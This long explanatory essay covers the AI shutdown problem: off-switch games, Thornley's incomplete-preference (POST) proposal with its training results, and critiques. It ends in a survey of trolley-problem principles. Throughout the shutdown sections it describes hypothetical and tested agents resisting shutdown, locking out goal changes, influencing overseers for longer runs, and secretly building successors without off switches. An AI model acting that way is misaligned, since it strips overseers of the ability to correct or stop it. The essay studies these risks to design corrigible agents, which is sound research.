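In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a positive reason for a robot to keep its off switch. Their robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can bypass the switch and act at once, turn itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human either to let it go ahead or to switch it off.

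Suppose the robot thinks that an act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is and will permit the act only if it is good. The robot's options are worth

acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

turning itself off: 0

waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human permits exactly those acts that are good for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the act being good and some to it being bad, because waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. A shutdown unrelated to the act's value, such as a lightning strike, would not give the robot this benefit. Waiting for one would be worth between 0 and 2.

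Unlike the indifferent agent, this robot has a motive to have a broken off switch repaired. It would get 6 with a working switch but only 2 without one, so it would give up as much as 4 for the repair.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer at rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. The threshold depends on how confident the robot is. Let p be its probability that the act is good, where p is at least a half. With the same stakes, waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10, so the robot waits only if

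e < 1 − p

The robot will wait for the human's decision only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks its own best guess is. If the robot is 99% sure, the human must err less than 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes act without permission. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also study a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about the act's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

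σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to permit an act as its value rises, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and a discerning human therefore give the robot more reason to wait, while a strong expectation that the act is good or bad gives it less. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and calculates its best choice for other beliefs and other kinds of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

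Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### A robot with the wrong model

The condition e < 1 − p uses the robot's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and that estimate may be far too low. Soares and colleagues gave an example before the off-switch game was published. Programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction but leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it has no doubt that inner satisfaction is the right goal, so it resists when people try to stop it from drugging them.

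*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which some robots have a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework that the off-switch game belongs to. A risky act is worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half, while a safe act is worth 1 to everyone. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. A faulty robot believes that the risky act is best for every user, so nothing a user tells it will change its choice. In 5% of games, a faulty robot meets a user for whom the risky act is worth −50. This reduces the average payoff by 2.5, more than the users could ever gain from the game. Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot assigns zero probability to the risky act being bad, so it ignores the switch if it even slightly doubts the user's reliability.

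Carey then tries several repairs:

- If programmers hard-wire the robot to obey shutdown orders, the user can ask for the safe act and switch off any robot that disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the state in which the button works, it will do so.
- A large reward for shutting down stops the faulty robot, but it also makes the working ones shut down, so nobody gains anything.
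- Compensation that matches what the robot would expect once it reached the button works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little. If it gains a little instead, perhaps by reusing the button's parts, it avoids the button.

If the robot were exactly indifferent at every moment, its preferences often wouldn't determine what it does. The human could break every tie, but then the robot would always be deferring and would have little autonomy.

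The theorem about waiting is still correct under its assumption that the robot's model is right. Carey objects that this is a poor assumption for a safety device, because people need an off switch most when something in the robot has gone wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a robot that has no motive to remove the module and a slight motive to keep it, even when much of its other code is faulty. Nobody in this exchange showed how to build a robot with those motives.

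### Is waiting the same as learning?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to one the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that an agent who maximizes expected utility never does worse, on average, by learning something before choosing, as long as it gives up nothing to learn it. Neth raises two doubts about this comparison in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025).

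The first is that some agents don't value free information. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Agents that follow theories like those built for the Allais and Ellsberg choices sometimes prefer not to know, so a designer who adopted such a theory could lose the guarantee of deference. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that thinks it might update wrongly will sometimes have reason to refuse free information.

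Neth's second doubt applies even to an ideal learner. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice and considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40, and waiting for a perfectly reliable answer is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her preference at rate e, waiting is worth

40.5 − 41e

which drops below 40 once e exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might mislead Rob because the line is noisy, because she is lying, or because she is deceiving herself. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would be happy to hear her answer but would book the hotel whatever she said. Learning what someone thinks is therefore different from letting them decide.

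Rob's behaviour is sensible if its beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. Once answers can mislead the robot, designers need to give it a suitable prior (its initial probabilities for what people want), and Neth thinks this is probably just as hard. A designer could also adjust the prior until the robot deferred in every test case, without learning much about whether it would defer in new ones.

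Neth concedes that such robots might defer most of the time. But for any error rate above zero, a robot will go ahead if it is confident enough, so some of the robots that overrule people will be confident and wrong. In Neth's high-stakes example, taken from Stuart Russell, an AI adopts a plan to stop climate change that also permanently turns the sky orange.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

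The human in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption but kept a perfectly rational human and a robot that shares her goals. In one of their examples, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the values of running the code:

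| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This plan averages 1 overall. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly helpful assistant should sometimes bypass the switch.

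Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is an optimal plan for the assistant if the human knows everything it knows, and that never waiting is optimal if the assistant knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, the assistant can defer less when the human learns more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number, and the plan is worth 1. When she can see the full number, the best plan is worth 4/3, but the assistant runs one kind of code without asking. Letting the two exchange short messages can also reduce deference.

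Bypassing the switch may not be bad in these cases, since the human gains from the plans on average. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. They leave open how often such cases occur, but their results refute the assumption that informing an overseer always makes an AI more deferential.

A robot may also know about a danger and still not ask, as Tong (2026) shows in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*. A warehouse robot detects a broken shelf bracket that its operator cannot see. Retrieving an item quickly is worth −840 to her if the bracket is broken and +430 if it is sound. She thinks the chance of such a hazard is 0.3, so she expects

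0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and would approve the retrieval. Asking her costs 100. If she doesn't treat the question itself as a warning, asking will change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she will stop it. Asking is then worthwhile as long as the robot thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that she minds such accidents. She may also learn what the robot's questions mean over repeated rounds, or learn from the accidents themselves.

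Part of the trouble is that the robot in Tong's model, unlike the one in the original game, cannot cancel the retrieval itself. But the example also raises a problem for the requirement that an agent must not try to get its button pressed, because the robot's warning is useful precisely when it leads to a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement, on the grounds that it may be good for an agent to encourage a shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. It also allows the right response to a shutdown request to depend on the circumstances. A replacement for the requirement would have to permit honest warnings but not the harmful provocation that Soares and colleagues warned about.

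### Which lessons carry over

The guarantee that a robot will always wait holds only in the simplest version of the off-switch game, but the reasoning behind it applies to every extension. Whether the robot waits depends on how much the human's decision adds to what the robot already believes, and on how reliable it takes that decision to be. Designers can use this to predict where deference will fail, for example when a robot has become very confident or when its overseer can't see what it sees. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that deference can also fail when the robot has some other way to learn about people's preferences. It may then disable the switch first, gather the information, and then decide.

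Under indifference, the compensation cancels the agent's motive to influence the button whatever its goals are, whereas the off-switch game assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the human. But the same calculation cancels any concern for what happens after a press, so the agent needs a separate motive to preserve its switch and pass it on to any agents it builds. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supplies one by ranking an agent's goals instead of adding them together, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a safety goal ranked above it. Its basic theorem covers a single step. The paper also shows that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa.

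It is less clear how much of this applies to the AI systems that companies train today. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that trained agents will usually treat their goals as settled, in which case the off-switch game's argument for deference would not apply to them. It also acknowledges Paul Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference could produce agents that reliably accept correction. Such agents would defer out of habits learned in training, without needing to calculate the value of waiting. Whether those habits would persist in situations unlike the training is an open question.

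Both approaches also assume that the agent maximizes a utility function, so for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Soares and colleagues suspected in 2015 that a solution might have to drop this assumption.

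## Do incomplete preferences solve the shutdown problem?

Decision theorists call this assumption completeness. Thornley proposes building agents with incomplete preferences, and found the idea by working out which assumptions make the shutdown problem hard.

### Why ordinary agents interfere

The agents that interfered with their buttons in earlier examples maximized expected utility, as do those in the theorems of Soares and colleagues. Thornley's First Theorem predicts the same behaviour from weaker assumptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists six:

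- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available. (Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory breaks this rule.)
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't mind probability moving between prospects when it is indifferent between them.
- It decides what to do now by predicting what it will choose later.
- It cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

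Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent with complete preferences will often prefer either to shut down or to keep running. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down today after making 5 paperclips and shutting down tomorrow after making 8. It would prefer to keep running if it could make 9 by tomorrow, and to shut down today if it could make only 7. The Third Theorem adds that a patient agent will accept a loss now to control the shutdown button later, and that a more patient agent will accept a larger loss. Designers can't simply remove this patience, because agents need it for long projects.

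*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may want to eat something foul it finds on a walk, yet drop it when told to. A shutdown request likewise gives an agent evidence that continuing could end badly, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish between obeying a request and evading it, so it won't satisfy the last of the six assumptions.

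This describes a well-trained agent well, but in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) wants a safeguard that still works when training has gone wrong. Teaching an agent to dislike resisting shutdown is difficult because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, it is fine for an agent to avoid shutdown by satisfying its user, but not by manipulating them. Some leading language models have avoided shutdown in artificial tests, though clearer instructions greatly reduced this.

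### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Incomplete preferences are ordinary. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No assignment of utilities allows this, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, even though the person prefers one to the other. The person has a gap in their preferences between pistachio and mint, and a small improvement to the mint doesn't remove it.

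Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent, ending in shutdown. The agents should have preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths.

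A paperclip-making agent that satisfies POST prefers making 9 paperclips in a two-day run to making 8. But it has no preference between making 5 in a one-day run and making 8, 9 or 9 million in a two-day run. Thornley compares POST to a view in population ethics on which populations can be compared only if they are the same size. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also argues for incomplete preferences, treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person.

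### When the time of shutdown is uncertain

An agent that chooses at random between short and long runs might also choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent will never be certain how long it will run, so whatever it does, it should give some probability to both an early and a late shutdown. Allowing and resisting shutdown are then gambles over the same possible run lengths, and the agent needs a further principle to rank them.

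The principle is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide which flavour you get, and you have no preference among the flavours. If the seller offered to bias the wheel for a dollar, you would keep your dollar. For a POST agent, this principle implies what Thornley calls Neutrality, that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between shutdown times.

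Suppose that training has gone wrong and an agent cares only about paperclips. It can allow a planned shutdown, or resist at the cost of one paperclip:

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| *Average number of paperclips* | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip at both times. The argument would work for almost any goal, as long as resisting leaves the agent less able to pursue that goal. Thornley expects that it nearly always will, because an agent can't put the time and energy it uses to resist toward its goal.

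This reasoning resembles the student's mistaken dominance argument for not studying. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares it to refusing to pay tax because you would be better off not paying whether or not you go to jail. Thornley replies that such reasoning fails only for someone who would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. The POST agent has no preference between making 2 paperclips in a long run and 1 in a short run, so it loses nothing by its own standards.

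Neutrality gives no advice when one option is better for an early shutdown and another for a late one. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 today or invest and earn $3 tomorrow, and its makers might shut it down tonight. Thornley adds further conditions, such as transitivity and a weak form of independence, and derives a rule called Neutrality+. If designers give the two shutdown times equal weight, the agent adds up what each option yields in each case:

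take the dollar: 1 + 1 = 2

invest: 0 + 3 = 3

The agent therefore invests. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. Armstrong's indifferent agent, by contrast, behaves as if shutdown will never come, so it would invest even if shutdown tonight were almost certain.

A person who believed they couldn't affect when they would die might take terrible risks. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn a further $100 if it is still running tomorrow. Stealing makes shutdown tonight 99% likely, and working makes it 1% likely. The user would gain $100 on average if the agent worked and $3 if it stole. But stealing earns $1 more than working whether the agent is shut down tonight or later, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but points out that the agent will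 then let people shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

### Rewarding random choice

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always chooses the same length of run. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward scheme called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which gives an agent less for repeating a length. The agent makes a series of attempts at the same task and cannot remember which lengths it chose before. Collecting a coin of value c earns

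reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c / m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, i is the number of the attempt, n is how many earlier attempts had the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of lengths available. Dividing by m, the most it could collect in a run of that length, stops long runs from earning more just because they contain more coins.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short one three times. If it collects everything it can on the fourth attempt, it earns 0.85 (0.9^1.5) for another short run and 1.17 (0.9^−1.5) for a long one. An agent that remembers its earlier choices could alternate between the lengths, but an agent without memory does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as it can in either.

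The tests took place in gridworlds, small grids of cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time and collects coins. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. In one example, shutdown comes after two moves, or after three if the agent steps on the button. It can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. The researchers score agents on two measures:

neutrality = −P(short) × log₂ P(short) − P(long) × log₂ P(long)

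usefulness = P(short) × (share of available coins collected in short runs) + P(long) × (share collected in long runs)

Neutrality is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length and 1 for an agent that chooses each length half the time. In the example, an agent that presses the button half the time and always gets the available coin scores 1 on both measures. But it collects coins worth 3 on average, while an agent that always pressed the button would collect 4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* calls this loss a "safety tax" and notes that it has no upper limit, since the longer run could contain any number of coins. However, an agent that always extends its run when there is more to gain might also resist shutdown.

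The agents in the 2024 study learned to be both useful and neutral. However, they were tabular, meaning they stored what they learned separately for each situation, so the study gave little evidence of how they would behave in unfamiliar settings.

### Results on held-out tasks

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks, which can apply what they learn to new grids, for 100 million steps with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. On held-out grids, the DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time would score 0.75, so the DReST agents were still some way from choosing evenly. Both scored 0.74 for usefulness, 11% and 18% higher than agents trained with an ordinary reward, although the ordinary agents had done better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues had not expected the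 DReST agents to be more useful on held-out grids, and suggest that choosing at random helps to prevent overfitting.

They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run, all with certain outcomes. The researchers then tested the models on 500 problems of the same form about new kinds of task. In another 500, shutdown times were uncertain and the model could pay to make a late shutdown more likely, as in the paperclip example. The training had included no choices of this sort, so these problems tested Thornley's prediction that POST would lead to Neutrality. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

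| Model | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | Problems where paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.009 | 1.000 | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen after training | 0.998 | 1.000 | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 0.709 | 0.944 | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama after training | 0.999 | 1.000 | 22.7% | 0.0% |

The behaviour transferred almost perfectly to new tasks of the same form, but only partly to tasks with uncertain shutdown times. Neutrality requires an agent never to give anything up to delay shutdown. A model that always gave its most likely answer would come very close to this, but language models often choose answers at random, according to the probability they assign to each. If the trained Qwen model gave something up for a delay 29.7% of the time, it would do so at least once in ten separate choices about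 97% of the time.

Further tests checked whether the models had learned the intended rule. Qwen favoured delaying shutdown when this also improved its score for each shutdown time, and was nearly indifferent when delay required no sacrifice. Llama was reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so improved its score for each shutdown time, so it seems to have learned a cruder habit of not interfering with shutdown. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, training reduced how often it influenced a human overseer to get a longer run, from 91% of the time to 47%.

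### Would an agent keep its preferences incomplete?

According to an old argument, incomplete preferences are unstable because others can exploit them. Suppose you prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either of them. You might swap the mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then the pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something you like less than what you started with. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) develop the argument that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them, by committing themselves in advance or by modifying themselves. A POST agent that did this could start to resist shutdown.

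In reply, Sami Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that such agents need not choose a plan worse than another they could have followed. Thornley replies, as critics of the argument about the Allais choices do, that an agent can stick to a plan. For example, it can refuse plain mint once it has given up mint with chips. Some philosophers think this is irrational because it lets past events affect present preferences. That would be a serious objection in the debate over Parfit's hitchhiker, but it matters much less in a design puzzle, since designers need only an agent that can follow its plan, whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

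But an agent that sticks to its plans might also defend them. A commenter on Thornley's earlier account of the proposal argues that the reward scheme teaches an agent to pick a length at random at the start and then carry out the best plan for that length. Such an agent would have reason to get rid of anyone who might press the button at random. Neutrality forbids this when the agent would have to give something up to do it, so the objection is that training may not produce Neutrality. Results from language models suggest that training produces some Neutrality, but not enough to rule out the commenter's scenario.

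Another reader doubts that training in simple environments will shape behaviour in the real world, and adds that if it did, researchers might as well train agents to be honest. Thornley answers that POST is easier to train than honesty, because anyone can observe how long a run lasted and so reward the agent accurately. The reader replies that a rule can be simple for people and still be unnatural for an AI system. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations, which would test this directly.

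Even a perfectly neutral agent can sometimes have a reason to interfere. Soares and colleagues' indifferent agent built an arm that would press its button after a coin landed tails, and Thornley describes a similar case. An agent will have earned $2 by the time its makers may shut it down. If it keeps running, it will earn nothing more after heads and $3 more after tails, but its makers will probably shut it down after tails. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails. These are its expected earnings:

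| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build the robot | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | $2.00 | $3.33 |

With the robot, a late shutdown more often follows tails. That makes a late shutdown better news, so the neutral agent builds the robot. Thornley replies that building a robot costs something. If it costs $1, both figures in the bottom row fall by $1 and the agent doesn't build it. With equal weights for the two shutdown times, however, Neutrality+ still recommends building any robot that costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley adds that a neutral agent won't pay extra to hide its actions, so people will probably notice in time to shut it down.

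### Modification, repair and new agents

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would also let people modify it, would repair its own safety devices, and would pass these habits on to any agents it built. Thornley deliberately limits the proposal to shutdown.

POST gives an agent no reason to accept new goals. Suppose the paperclip agent will shut down tomorrow whatever happens, and tonight its makers want it to start making staples instead. It will make 1 paperclip by then if it lets them change its goal, and 2 if it spends effort locking them out. Both runs are the same length, so the agent prefers the one with more paperclips and locks its makers out. They could avoid this by shutting it down before retraining it, which is how Thornley expects people to correct mistakes. This should work unless the agent has already arranged for something else to carry on its work.

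In a reply to a reader's question about such arrangements, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone gives no guarantee, because a POST agent will build new agents if doing so helps for every possible shutdown time. It adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that making capable agents without this neutrality would probably require a training process that people could notice.

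A critic of Thornley's earlier account describes an agent that secretly builds a successor with no off switch. Building it openly would be easier, but people who know about the successor will fight it even if they leave the original agent running. For a given shutdown time, secrecy can therefore be worth the extra effort. Thornley called this a "nice point" and replied that an agent that acts openly and is still running has learned that people are willing to cooperate. The critic thinks it is very unclear what an agent should conclude in such an unlikely situation.

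Repairs are a problem for a different reason. A neutral agent won't spend resources to make shutdown either more or less likely, so it won't spend any on repairing its shutdown button if the repair would only change when shutdown comes. The robot in the off-switch game would spend resources on the same repair. A neutral agent also won't spend resources to send an honest warning if the warning would only bring shutdown sooner. Designers would have to train it to value repairs and warnings for other reasons.

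A neutral robot's behavior depends on what counts as shutdown. If being hit by a car counted, the robot would not wait for traffic to clear before crossing a road. Thornley avoids this by counting only the arrival of a particular signal as shutdown, so the robot can prefer an undamaged run to a damaged one of the same length. Designers might similarly try to train an agent to have no preference about when people change its goals. In a footnote, Thornley credits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) with the idea that POST-like conditions could apply wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within certain contexts but not between them. To apply this idea to other kinds of correction, designers would have to identify each kind in advance and define it precisely enough to base rewards on it.

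## Why has no principle settled the trolley cases?

Moral philosophers test a principle about trolleys by imagining further cases. They have no behaviour to observe, unlike researchers who can train a model to be neutral about shutdown on one set of problems and then watch what it does on another. Philosophers have tested principles this way since 1967, and one after another has failed on a new case.

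### Double effect and Foot's alternative

The first principle in the sequence, the doctrine of double effect, is much older than the trolley cases. Catholic writers on medicine relied on it, and Foot (1967) set out to replace it in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The doctrine separates what a person intends, as a goal or as a means to one, from what they merely foresee. In its usual form, it forbids intending an innocent person's death, even as a means to a greater good, but sometimes permits causing a death as a side effect if the good is large enough.

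This explains Foot's original contrast between the tram driver and the judge. The driver's plan doesn't require the lone workman to die. If the workman escaped by finding a foothold on the tunnel wall, the driver would have no reason to kill him. The judge's plan does require the innocent man's death, so if the hanging failed, the judge would have to kill him another way.

Foot saw a difficulty for the doctrine of double effect in deciding what counts as intended. In her example, explorers are trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in the exit, and they have a stick of dynamite. They might say they intend only to clear the exit and foresee his death. If that excuse works, the doctrine forbids almost nothing, so its defenders have to explain how closely connected two effects must be before intending one means intending both.

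Foot's main counterexample to the doctrine is a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. That patient's death would be no use to anyone, so it is a side effect, and as in the tram case, one person would die and five would live. The doctrine therefore permits making the gas, but Foot thinks making it would be wrong.

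Foot's own principle is that negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, are generally stricter than positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody either way, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge and the hospital would injure one person to help others, which the stricter duty rules out. If a doctor's supply of a drug could save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, only positive duties are involved, and Foot thinks the five should get it. Elizabeth Anscombe disputed even this verdict in a reply printed straight after Foot's article. She argued that none of the five has a claim to the drug, so a doctor who gives it all to the one patient wrongs nobody.

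Thomson's bystander case shows that Foot's principle forbids too much, since the bystander may apparently kill one person rather than let five die. (Lillehammer notes that Thomson's first version, from 1976, had a passenger instead of a bystander.) In *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013), Kamm argues that the principle also permits too much. Suppose the driver cannot steer, but can press a button that topples a fat man off a bridge and into the trolley's path. He is still choosing between killing five and killing one, so by Foot's principle he should press it. Kamm thinks this is as wrong as cutting up the surgeon's visitor. She says the same of a driver who could stop the trolley with a bomb, knowing that a fragment would kill someone nearby.

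Kamm also considers a driver who has been thrown from the trolley and lands beside a switch. If he does nothing now, he only lets the five die, although he will have killed them because he set the trolley going. Kamm thinks he may turn the trolley. Revising Foot's principle so that a person may kill one to avoid becoming the killer of five would permit this, but it would also permit the surgeon in an earlier case of Thomson's to cut up a visitor to save five patients he had poisoned. Hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may do that.

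### Thomson's exemption for existing threats

In 1985 Thomson proposed a principle about how the five are saved. Killing one person to save five is permissible only if

1. you save the five by making the thing that already threatens them threaten the one instead, and
2. the steps you take to do this do not themselves infringe a stringent right of the one.

The first condition forbids making the gas, because the fumes are a new threat. Thomson thinks you could deflect fumes towards the one if they were already drifting towards the five from a neighbouring building. The second condition forbids pushing the man off the footbridge. Toppling someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto a side track infringes no one's rights.

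Thomson adjusted the second condition as she tried it on further cases. Suppose the man is leaning on the bridge's handrail, and you could make him fall by wobbling it. Wobbling a handrail infringes no right, so Thomson counted everything you must bring about by wobbling it, including toppling the man, as part of your means. She then imagined a bystander who can work the switch only with a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track. People told her that the bystander may use it, so she limited the condition to stringent rights. In her last variant, a mayor has invited hospital patients to picnic on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever use it. Thomson thought that the mayor clearly may not turn a trolley onto a patient there. She was greatly surprised that some people disagreed, and concluded that they considered the patient's right less stringent than she did.

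The table compares the three principles on the main cases. Thomson wrote hers with bystanders in mind, and the last two rows extend it to drivers.

| Case | Thomson's or Kamm's verdict | Double effect | Foot's duties | Thomson's two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver turns the trolley | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Bystander turns it | permissible | permissible | **wrong** | permissible |
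| Bystander turns it in Loop | permissible | **wrong** | **wrong** | permissible |
| Bystander pushes the man | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Hospital makes the gas | wrong | **permissible** | wrong | wrong |
| Driver topples the man | wrong | wrong | **permissible** | wrong |
| Driver sets off the bomb | wrong | **permissible** | **permissible** | wrong |

Entries in bold conflict with the verdict. Thomson's conditions match all seven verdicts, but she knew the first five cases when she wrote the conditions. The match on the last two is some evidence that the conditions transfer, although both are close variants of cases she had used. She offered little other support. She admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain this exemption and no other, and she recommended it partly because it allowed the acts that seem permissible and ruled out the ones that don't. The word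 "stringent" also leaves much room to adjust the principle, as the mayor's case shows.

### Turntables and tractors

Kamm also has a counterexample to the first condition. The five are sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. We cannot divert the trolley. We can turn the table to move the five out of its way, but the table's movement will kill a bystander. Kamm thinks we may turn the table. But on Thomson's principle we may not, because the trolley never threatens the bystander.

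Lillehammer summarizes Kamm's alternative, the Doctrine of Productive Purity, as the idea that goods brought about improperly are not morally justified. Roughly, it is wrong to produce a greater good through a death, or through a mere means that causes a death, but a death caused by the good itself is permissible, even if it helps to preserve that good.

In the turntable case, moving the five clear is itself the good, and that movement kills the bystander. In Switch, the trolley's moving away is itself the five's escape, and it then kills the man on the side track. The bomb case is different because the explosion is only a step towards anyone's escape, and a fragment from the explosion kills the bystander. In Loop, the five escape when the trolley leaves their track, but it would come back round and hit them if the man's body did not stop it. His death therefore preserves their escape but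 doesn't produce it.

Powers's *Moral Overfitting* quotes Kamm's two Tractor cases, which make even finer distinctions. In the first, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five. If we turn the trolley, it will hit a man, and the collision will stop the tractor. As in Loop, the five survive only because the trolley hits him. But the tractor was already coming before anyone turned the trolley, so the five are still in danger when the trolley leaves their track. The man's death produces their safety, so Kamm's doctrine forbids turning the trolley. In the second case, the trolley presses a switch as it turns away, and the switch stops the tractor. The man still dies, but his death plays no part in saving the five.

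So whether we may use a man's body can depend on whether the danger he blocks existed before we acted. Kamm connects such constraints with general ideas about the status of persons, which could in principle support them independently of the cases. Those ideas seem a natural basis for a ban on using people, but it is harder to see why they would protect the man in front of the tractor more than the man on the loop, since both die and both are needed to block a danger.

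### Thomson withdraws a verdict

Thomson did the opposite in 2008, keeping Foot's simple principle and giving up the verdict that had refuted it. As Kamm explains the argument, Thomson begins by giving the bystander a third option. He can turn the trolley right, killing a workman, turn it left, killing himself, or do nothing.

- If you want to do a good deed and can pay its cost yourself, you may do it only if you pay. So the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman.
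- Nobody has to give up their life to save five strangers, so he may do nothing.
- In the ordinary case he has no way to pay the cost himself. But if he would have refused to pay it, he cannot decently make the workman pay instead.

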